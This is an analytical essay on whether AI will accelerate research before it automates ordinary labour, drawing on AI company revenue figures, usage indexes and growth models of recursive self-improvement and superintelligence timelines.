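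Health gains are harder to capture in GDP. A cheap pill that prevented most cancers might barely raise GDP, and could even lower it if hospitals then did less work, yet people would value the pill enormously. Amodei and Hassabis emphasise cures and longer lives among AI's benefits, so an argument based on GDP only partly addresses their case.

Barnett replies to such criticism that R&D is different from technological progress. A new treatment also needs factories, instruments, infrastructure and many people to test and deliver it, and broad automation would provide all of these. This is a fair account of what produces the treatment, but it leaves open how much the treatment is worth. If GDP undervalues medical progress, it also undervalues the research behind it.

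A government might also care about the balance of power between countries, which research on chips, weapons or computer security could change while adding little to growth.

Learning on the job is the only omission that favours Erdil and Barnett. Workers often find better ways to do things, and firms copy them, without anyone recording it as R&D. On the Bureau's figures, TFP has grown by 0.9% a year since 1987, and R&D spillovers explain only about 0.4 percentage points of that. Some of the rest must come from learning on the job. An AI that matched card payments at thousands of banks might learn a great deal about how to do it better, and broad automation would then speed up technical progress without formal R&D. This is plausible but still a guess, because the accounts don't separate the effects of learning from those of better management or luck.

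### Whether research takes every human skill

Erdil and Barnett's other argument, which doesn't depend on growth figures, is that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. They are responding to people who think of research as abstract reasoning, which AI is good at, and so expect AI to automate science before everything else.

Their main example is the medical scientist. They thought reasoning alone could handle six of the job's 14 tasks: setting standard dosages, teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, conferring with health departments and advising doctors. Of these six, only setting standard dosages is among the job's five most important tasks, which also include preparing tissue samples.

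Some of the labels are debatable. "Plan and direct studies" is marked as more than reasoning, although much of the planning happens at a desk. In TasteVal, models designed experiments well while another agent carried them out. A finer list would probably split such tasks, assigning more of the thinking to AI but not the handling of samples.

To see whether other fields were similar, Erdil and Barnett had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need skilled computer use, and those that need physical presence. Many of the tasks needed more than reasoning. A language model's labels are weak evidence, but few people would dispute that chemists and biologists do physical work.

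By contrast, nearly all of the more than sixty AI R&D tasks on Epoch AI's own list are done on a computer, apart from looking after the hardware. The other half of the argument was that models couldn't work through long projects or keep track of what they were doing, and in March 2025 that was an obstacle. The best time horizon was about an hour then and is up to 27 hours now. AI could plausibly automate most AI research while remaining unable to do physical jobs such as nursing or roof repair.

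An AI that could do all of an AI researcher's work could probably do an accountant's too, though. The argument seems right about other jobs done at a computer, but not about most jobs done away from one.

AI research might be the first desk job to be automated. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them saves money even when the AI is expensive to run. A laboratory can tolerate many failed ideas if a few are very good, whereas an accountant has to be right nearly every time. AI research also requires no licence, and AI companies know this work better than any other and have years of records to train on. But research means doing what nobody has done before, with no established method and often no agreed test of success. Models have been weakest at this kind of work, and they are still poor at choosing problems.

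The argument also applies only to complete automation. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of AI's contribution had come from assisting people, and a model that does half of a researcher's work can speed up research long before it can replace anyone. The order in which AI becomes able to take over whole jobs may therefore be a poor guide to where it is useful first. Records of usage and revenue can show where that is.

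## What AI is used and paid for today

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third.

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The research firm Sacra, in its company profile *Anthropic*, estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the two companies' combined figure at $30 billion at the start of the year, so it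 has more than quadrupled.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue. OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales, which was 20% before 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three companies, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If Anthropic had counted only a fifth of those sales, its revenue for that half-year would have been about $10 billion instead of $16.3 billion.

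### What customers are buying

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, divides revenue by how customers pay, not by what they use Claude for. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from customers who pay by usage and 21% from subscriptions. The subscriptions include business plans, so individual subscribers account for less than 21%.

Most of the money comes from a small number of large customers. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months and together supplied 74% of revenue. These customers spent an average of about $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million or so averaged roughly $230.

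Coding agents seem to bring in much of this money. Employers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan pay less than $75 a month on average for a user who doesn't use Claude Code (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). They pay about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month, for a user in the top 5% of Claude Code users on that plan.

None of these figures separates customer service from other office work, or research from ordinary programming. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Anthropic reports no separate revenue from scientific research. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these probably include other AI companies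 that train their models on Claude's answers. Payments from those companies would be revenue from AI R&D.

As a rough upper estimate, research accounts for about a third of Anthropic's revenue. This assumes that coding brings in 80% of revenue, that a third of the code is for R&D, and that rival AI companies supply another 6% of revenue. All three numbers are guesses, and I deliberately chose high ones. If companies instead bought AI in the proportions that Erdil and Barnett give for spending on labour, only about 5% of revenue would come from research. Under both estimates, customers pay mostly for ordinary work.

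Less is known about OpenAI's revenue. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, lists subscriptions, payments for usage, and advertising as sources of revenue, and says that OpenAI's products reach more than a billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses. Advertising in ChatGPT recently reached $3 billion a year. Advertisers pay for people's attention, so this revenue is a poor measure of how much labour the model does.

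### Revenue and the value of the work

Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users, because people usually buy things that are worth more to them than the price, and many people use AI for free. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A customer who kept giving Claude the same tasks would get the same work done, but Anthropic's revenue from that customer would fall by the same share. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's total revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

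One could try to correct for this by estimating what the work would have cost if people had done it. Redwood Research estimated that models do tasks at the limit of their ability for roughly 3% of what human labour would cost. If that held for all of the two companies' $130 billion, AI would be doing over $4 trillion worth of human work a year, or nearly 4% of the world's output.

That is almost certainly far too much, because customers also pay for failed attempts, someone often has to check the result, and much of the work is new. Friar gives the example of a business that can now fix a process that used to need too much of a specialist's time. The fix may be valuable, but it replaces no paid work, because the business would never have paid a specialist to do it.

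Faster work doesn't always mean less labour. Sacra mentions that the accounting firm PwC cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Most of those ten weeks may have been waiting time, in which case the insurer gets a much quicker decision but saves few hours of work.

### What people ask AI to do

The most detailed study of the work people use AI for is the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Claude matches anonymised conversations to the job tasks in O\*NET. For example, a request to find out why two sets of accounts don't agree might match a bookkeeper's task of checking figures.

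In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude assess how complex the task in each conversation was, how much freedom the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the conversation was for work, education or personal use. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, which matches METR's results.

Coding was the most common use of Claude in February 2026, at 35% of conversations, according to The Decoder. It was moving from the Claude website to the API, which programs use to send requests directly to the model. Use of the website was becoming more varied, and the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months earlier.

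The Index distinguishes automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of businesses' API use as automation, compared with about half of use on the website. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the share of augmentation had since risen slightly on both. People were not steadily handing over more tasks, even though the models were improving quickly.

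Neither percentage measures how many jobs AI has taken over. If a shop's software has Claude sort every incoming email, the Index counts that as automation whether or not an employee used to do it. Counting conversations also gives a one-line question the same weight as a long coding session, although the session may cost the customer hundreds of times as much. Automation's share of revenue could therefore differ greatly from its share of conversations.

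AI R&D is particularly hard to identify, because O\*NET's entries are too broad and the same code can serve either research or ordinary work. In June, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that labels what each conversation produces. The labels help separate code from documents but don't show what the code is for.

In figures published by OpenAI, Friar reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many different tasks. This suggests that people keep finding new uses, but it doesn't show how many of those uses are paid work.

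### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations in the American economy. Hundreds of experts helped write the tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still.

A model that matches experts on such tasks had only a small effect on the economy, though the effect should have been enormous if the model could do those experts' jobs. The article attributes this to the familiar gap between tidy benchmark tasks and messy real work.

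Its author then tried to hand over three parts of his own job at Epoch AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a website that worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the real model, and some features were missing.
- **Writing an article from survey data.** Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a passable draft and then received about forty comments over two rounds. So many small errors remained that the author would have preferred to start again.
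- **Copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.** This takes a person about two hours. Claude tried to read the document one screenshot at a time, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

AI did worst on the dullest task, copying the article. At the time, models were particularly weak at operating ordinary software through a screen, with time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures. At that rate, a model with a five-hour horizon on programming tasks would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on tasks like copying the article.

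One person's three tasks are a small sample, and the models are now several generations old. The author gave each task a 5% to 10% chance of being something AI could do by the end of 2026. Newer models are much better, but in November even the best still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The author would have kept his job even if AI had succeeded at all three tasks. He expects his work to shift towards whatever AI still does badly. For instance, if Claude wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Such a worker gets more done but stays employed, which may be why AI has had so little effect on employment despite its high scores on tests of paid work.

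### How Anthropic divides its computing power

An AI company can use its chips to serve customers today or to develop better models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* worked out the division from the prospectus:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Total spending on computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
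| Serving paying customers | 44% at most | 27% at most |
| Free access to Claude (estimate) | 5% at most | 7% at most |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | 52% at least | 66% at least |

Revenue grew 14-fold, yet the share of computing going to paying customers fell. Anthropic also says customers consistently wanted more computing than it had. It was therefore turning away business while spending about two-thirds of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers.

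Anthropic could probably have earned billions more in those six months by moving chips from research to customers. Each dollar of computing for customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. An additional dollar would have brought in less, since Anthropic might have had to lower its prices to find more buyers, and it also pays fees to the companies that resell Claude.

The division shows that Anthropic expects research to be worth more than the sales it gave up, but not that the company expects to sell research. A better model sells for more and can do more kinds of work, so Anthropic may be investing in research now to sell ordinary labour later.

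Anthropic may not have planned the exact proportions either. It orders chips 12 to 18 months before they arrive and can't know how much computing power customers will want by then. When demand exceeds what it has, it rents more at higher prices, which helped push it into an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

The 66% also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, some of it in sales and other departments. Since April 2026, this internal use has been worth more each month, at customer prices, than the company's staff costs excluding pay in shares. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Customer prices overstate what this use costs Anthropic, because the company spends only about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue.

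Anthropic told investors that this internal use speeds up its development and that the gains compound because each version of Claude helps build the next. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan.

To meet its spending commitments, though, Anthropic will probably need a good deal of revenue from occupations other than software engineering. It has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that it will need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to pay for this. Epoch AI counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States with a median salary of $133,000, or roughly $226 billion a year in total. If Anthropic did all of that work for half the price, it would earn $113 billion a year. It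 could also sell to software companies abroad, but that probably wouldn't bring in enough to cover the rest.

### Why national figures show so little

As most of the forecasters in Todd's review had expected, AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026.

Part of the explanation is that AI is still a small industry. All generative AI brings in nearly $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. That is less than 0.2% of the world's output of about $118 trillion. If every dollar spent on AI produced three dollars' worth of extra output, the total gain would be about 0.5%. Spread over two years, it would add a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. The effect would be larger in countries that use AI heavily, such as the United States, but economists would still struggle to separate it from normal fluctuations in growth.

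Some gains from AI never appear in economic statistics. If a student gets free help from AI with an essay, or an office worker uses it to finish early and goes home without telling anyone, GDP stays the same. When a business buys AI to do its accounts, the purchase raises measured productivity only if the business then produces more or spends less on something else. That can take years if it first has to reorganise its work.

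Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are an even worse guide. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. A company may also use AI instead of hiring, which leaves no layoff to count. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, while its staff grew only about fivefold. Most of that difference comes from selling a product that costs little to copy, but Anthropic gives Claude part of the credit. Any jobs Claude replaced there were ones Anthropic never created, so they would not appear in layoff counts.

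The figures could have missed large gains for these reasons, but that doesn't prove the gains exist. If AI were already doing $4 trillion worth of work that people used to be paid for, the loss would be about 6% of all labour income, assuming labour earns 60% of output worldwide as it does in the United States. Economists would have noticed a loss that large. The weak national figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet replaced labour on that scale.

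### Testing the 2025 prediction

Erdil and Barnett predicted in a March 2025 article for Epoch AI that several waves of automation would disrupt ordinary jobs and reshape labour markets around the world before AI greatly accelerated science and technology. They expected that acceleration only once AI had "mastered the messy and complex demands of real-world work".

AI research was the first field to speed up. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, while employment had hardly changed. Mathematics has also advanced quickly, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. AI made a large difference to research in both fields while it still struggled with routine office software.

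This counts against the order Erdil and Barnett predicted, but it doesn't refute their prediction. They were writing about explosive progress in the economy, medicine or technology as a whole, and a doubling at one AI company is much less than that. There is no comparable evidence that drug development or battery design has sped up. AI research and mathematics also need little physical work, so the prediction could be wrong about these two fields and still right about most others.

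Their explanation of where AI progress comes from also looks weaker. They expected it to come mainly from more computing power, with AI's own research playing a small part. Growth in computing power still accounts for much of the progress, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

The argument that companies capture little of the value of their discoveries also doesn't apply well to AI companies. Anthropic can use a better training method in its next model, keep the details secret and charge every customer for the improvement. That may be why Anthropic uses so much of its own product.

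In 2025, Erdil and Barnett advised AI companies to concentrate on ordinary work, such as operating commercial software, because it would be more profitable than building brilliant assistants for biologists. They were right about what customers would pay for, as most of what AI companies earn comes from labour unrelated to research. Anthropic's revenue has since grown greatly from coding and office work, and the company still reports no significant revenue from science.

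However, they also expected automation to spread across a very wide range of industries, while the revenue depends heavily on programming. You and Bye think this year's growth may have come from coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness in late 2025. If so, revenue could level off once most programmers have a coding agent, unless AI crosses a similar threshold in other jobs. The slower growth at Anthropic in the third quarter and at OpenAI in the autumn is consistent with that explanation, but a shortage of chips at Anthropic or a disappointing new model at OpenAI could also explain it.

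The claim about the order of events is therefore still unsettled for research outside AI and mathematics. Erdil and Barnett will have been right about most of science if AI takes over much of the work in customer service, accounting and administration while new medicines keep arriving at the usual rate. They will have been wrong if medicines start arriving much faster while those fields still employ about as many people as now.

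## Growth models that include both research and labour

Revenue records show what AI earns today, but not what would happen if AI took over much more research, ordinary work, or both. Economists study that with growth models, which are sets of equations that calculate an economy's output year by year from stated assumptions. Their predictions about AI vary widely, mostly because they use different assumptions about how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much the work AI can't do holds back the rest.

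### Goods and ideas

Automation raises growth in these models through the production of goods and services and through the production of ideas. The first channel can make growth much faster than today even without new ideas. In an economy where the elasticity of output is 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 32%, since 2^0.4 is about 1.32. But if AI can do the workers' tasks, the economy can build AI workers as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in building more of each.

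In idea production, machines take over research tasks, so discoveries arrive sooner and raise productivity everywhere. The usual equation is the one behind Jones's estimates of research's past contribution, rewritten to give the number of new ideas instead of their growth rate:

new ideas per year = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

As before, A is the stock of ideas, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, but R now includes research effort by AI as well as by people. With a fixed number of researchers, productivity grows by the same percentage every year if β is zero, and by a smaller percentage each year if β is above zero. For the whole American economy β is about 3, so each time productivity doubles, growth falls to an eighth of its previous rate unless the number of researchers rises eightfold.

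In the software feedback loop, AI researchers improve the software they run on. Suppose that doubling the software's efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, because twice as many researchers are working on it, and the third takes less than seven. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only 48 months in total, at which point efficiency would be infinite. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress continues to slow.

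In the equation, the loop speeds up when λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the return to research.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so something must stop the doubling times from getting shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on how long one trip round the loop takes. Growth can only become infinite within a finite time if the length of each trip rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least three months, for example, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity.

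### When experiments are scarce

AI R&D also needs chips for experiments, and better software doesn't make more chips. Let L be research labour, by people or AI, and E experimental computing. With equal weights, the standard formula is:

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. The bottleneck for an elasticity of 0.7 follows in four steps:

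1. ρ is (0.7 − 1)/0.7, or about −0.43.
2. If L and E both start at 1, research output is 1.
3. As L grows without limit and E stays at 1, L^(−0.43) shrinks to zero.
4. Research output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 2^(7/3), or about 5.

Unlimited research labour therefore makes research only about five times as productive. At an elasticity of 1 the formula turns into the square root of L × E, and the ceiling disappears:

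| Research labour | Output, elasticity 0.7 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is exactly 1, experiments are still essential, and a hundred times the labour gives only ten times the research. Greenblatt's formula for R&D speedups also has this form. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace experiments. At an elasticity of 2, research without experiments would continue at a quarter of its starting rate.

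The first row shows why nobody knows the true elasticity. A laboratory that doubled its research labour would get nearly the same result in all three cases, so experience so far provides little evidence on whether there is a hard ceiling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an attempt to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of researchers and computing was inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Judging by the table, asking about a hundred times the researchers would reveal more, though managers would have less experience to base an answer on.

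The ceiling also depends on s, the share of the research budget that goes to labour, and equals (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of training frontier models. With s at one third and an elasticity σ of 0.7, the ceiling is only 2.6.

### Two readings of the bottleneck

Erdil and Barnett use this argument in their article for Epoch AI to dismiss a "software-only singularity", in which the software feedback loop keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They had earlier put its chances at about 50%, assuming research needed only researchers. But they think research probably needs experiments too, and that at an elasticity of 0.7 the acceleration would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

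A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, the return to research is 1, and AI suddenly supplies unlimited research labour. Research initially speeds up fivefold, but each gain makes the next one harder, so the pace is back to its original level by the time efficiency has risen fivefold. That rise would take about nine months, compared with almost 18 at the old pace. An AI company would make much faster progress during those months, but there would be no singularity.

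Their figure of 0.7 is for workers and machines in manufacturing. Their only evidence from AI itself is that experimental computing and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other kinds of software. This could happen if progress depended on experiments, but also if investors had spent heavily on researchers and chips at the same time.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth make the opposing case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They conclude from past progress in software that the return to research could well be high enough for the loop to speed up. They also argue that the limited supply of chips and the months it takes to train each new model would not necessarily stop the acceleration, because better software lets experiments use less compute and better researchers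 learn more from each one.

The two sides have similar views on how hard ideas are to find, but differ mainly over how much compute a useful experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, then software that is ten times as efficient lets them run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the fivefold ceiling doesn't apply. But if an idea has to be tested in a training run nearly as large as the company's biggest, the company can't run more experiments until it has more chips. Wang and colleagues' records of past experiments were useful across different setups, but all the models were small, so they don't settle this.

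### Weak links across the economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same logic to the whole economy, modelling production as a chain of tasks whose weakest links limit output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of research in which computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

Their model works like this:

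1. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.
2. Tasks replace each other poorly. The elasticity is 0.3 in the March 2026 version of the paper.
3. The economy spends part of its output on research, and new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people.
4. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

The model therefore contains a feedback loop in which automation leads to ideas and ideas lead to more automation, but weak links limit it. Software is about 2% of the American economy. If it became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, the ceiling formula gives a GDP gain of less than 1% at an elasticity of 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 20%.

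In their main scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Annual growth rises from 2.0% to only about 2.6% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is about 15% higher than if growth had stayed constant. These figures come from slides for a talk Jones gave in May 2026, which have slightly newer results than the March paper.

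In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. By 2040, growth reaches 13% a year and income is about 3.2 times its trend level. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The scenario starts in 2020 with growth at 4.7%, more than double the actual rate, so it describes an acceleration that hasn't yet appeared in national figures.

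The main scenario rests on a weak measurement, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". To calculate how fast machines have improved, they needed to know what share of tasks machines did in the past. They asked ChatGPT, which estimated 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If tasks were really automated at half that speed, the minimum gap between the progress of machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

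Critics mostly attack the assumption that the future will resemble the past. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the divide between the two groups to weak links, which economists take far more seriously. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots might match human workers by about 2030. The elasticity, which the blog reports as 0.2 in a later version of the paper, would then hardly matter, because human labour would no longer be a weak link, though energy might be.

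In the model, output can explode even at a low elasticity if machines can do every task. But the blog's argument that robots will arrive early relies on trends in cognitive tasks, such as METR's time horizons, and progress on those tasks doesn't show that machines will soon rewire old buildings cheaply.

### Growth driven by broad automation

GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, starts from computing power instead of the history of automation. Chip spending and software improvements determine how much effective computing power AI has, and that determines which tasks it can do. AI works alongside people on those tasks, and investors decide how much of the output to spend on more chips. Because more chips mean more AI workers, the economy can expand its workforce through investment, just as it adds factories.

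Growth in GATE therefore comes largely from broad automation. The model includes research that improves chips and software, but the extra AI workers mostly do ordinary work. GATE expresses Erdil and Barnett's argument in equations, and Erdil helped build it. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the studies in which AI could produce explosive growth.

Automation pays for more automation in both GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model, so they differ mostly in how quickly the weak links disappear. In GATE, enough computing power removes them, and computing power has been growing several-fold a year. Jones and Tonetti extend a historical trend in which the last tasks are very slow to automate.

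| Argument or model | What AI automates | What holds it back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett on AI R&D | AI research, on a fixed stock of chips | Too few experiments | The loop fizzles out |
| Davidson and Eth | All of AI research, on a fixed stock of chips | Ideas get harder to find | The loop could run away |
| Jones and Tonetti | Production and research at the same pace | Tasks that still need people | Growth speeds up slowly |
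| GATE | More tasks as computing power grows | The cost and speed of adding chips | Growth can become very fast |

Jones and Tonetti also assume that research becomes automated exactly as fast as everything else, because in their model the economy buys research with ordinary output. They therefore leave out the case that worries Davidson and Eth, in which AI takes over AI research while most other work still needs people. Davidson and Eth's argument is about software and doesn't show how much richer anyone would become.

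A growth model described in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* sets the elasticity between human and AI tasks at 1, which rules out bottlenecks. The economists who built it think bottlenecks matter in reality, but that automating new tasks quickly enough could offset them. They add that if the feedback is only just strong enough for an explosion, the explosion might take many decades to show in output.

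### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much one improvement in AI helps to produce the next, so they don't need to know the whole shape of the research formula. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that they want to forecast capabilities and need to know whether to expect an acceleration.

They call progress self-sustaining if it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as staff and chips. This requires the product of three quantities to be above 1:

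return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They base the link between software and ability on the relationship between the ECI and training compute. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e) raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect. The middle quantity then has to be above 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means that each extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

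To estimate the figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end, which is what Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. A fourfold rise over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or 0.087 per point, which they round to 9%.

If software efficiency triples, the ECI rises by about seven points. At the threshold, those seven points would triple research effort, just enough to keep progress at the same rate. At 0.087, they would multiply research effort by less than 1.9, so progress would slow without more people or chips.

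A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a lot. At 0.087, each gain leads to another 0.56 times as large, and the series adds up to about 2.3 times the original gain. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before therefore does not prove that progress has become self-sustaining, especially since Anthropic was also adding staff and chips.

The estimate of 0.087 is rough because it combines figures for two different models. The fourfold uplift came from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's work rather than research as a whole, which needs experiments too. Both of these problems with the fourfold figure suggest that the true value is lower than 0.087. However, an average since early 2025 could hide a recent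 rise.

Anthropic's later polls allow a crude check for such a rise. Reported uplift went from about 4 in March to about 12 in October. Models gained roughly 10 to 17 points over those seven months, depending on whether the trend is taken from TasteVal or Anthropic's own index. Tripling over that range works out at 0.06 to 0.11 per point, still below the threshold. METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, so this check suggests only that large reported uplift doesn't by itself imply a runaway loop.

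The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of how fast software improves vary widely. If the inputs to research triple each year, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list imply very different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 1.0 | 0.154 |
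| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With the last of these, the loop would already be self-sustaining at 0.087. The inputs may also have been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even a loop that crosses the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient halves the computing the run needs, and then the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some software improvements may also help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could discover them but not benefit from them.

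### From a test score to a forecast

Cunningham and colleagues' model does not include research taste. Forecasters had set its value by judgement, which Jaffe and Sherburn replaced with a measurement from TasteVal, their test of how well AI models design experiments.

The first step was to plot each model's compute multiplier against its ECI score instead of its release date. Since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before that.

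They then put the new rate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, once AI has fully automated coding, the speed of further progress depends heavily on how fast research taste improves. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes sooner than the last, even without other improvements. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 had taste doubling about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn changed that to 4.6 and ran 10,000 simulations:

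| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone produces a runaway loop | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, moves about 19 months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for TasteVal's rate extends to 8.8, which is slower than the rate Kokotajlo had assumed, so TasteVal is also compatible with no change to the forecast or a slight delay. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

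In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better taste makes experimental computing more productive. A doubling every 4.6 ECI points is a growth rate of ln(2)/4.6, or 0.151 per point. This is just below the threshold, but the model weights it by the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. The rest of the effect comes from better AI researchers. They estimate that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI researchers, based on a 2023 study of how far extra computing while a model runs can replace extra training.

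At the middle of that range, 0.225, a laboratory that spends half its budget on experiments, half on AI researchers and nothing on people is above the threshold. Its total is half of 0.151 plus half of 0.225, or 0.188. If it spends a third each on people, experiments and AI researchers, the total drops to 0.125, and even at the top of the range it reaches only 0.150. On this measurement, the loop can cross the threshold only if AI does nearly all of the research.

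The results depend on these assumptions, listed roughly from least to most secure:

| Assumption | Which result needs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
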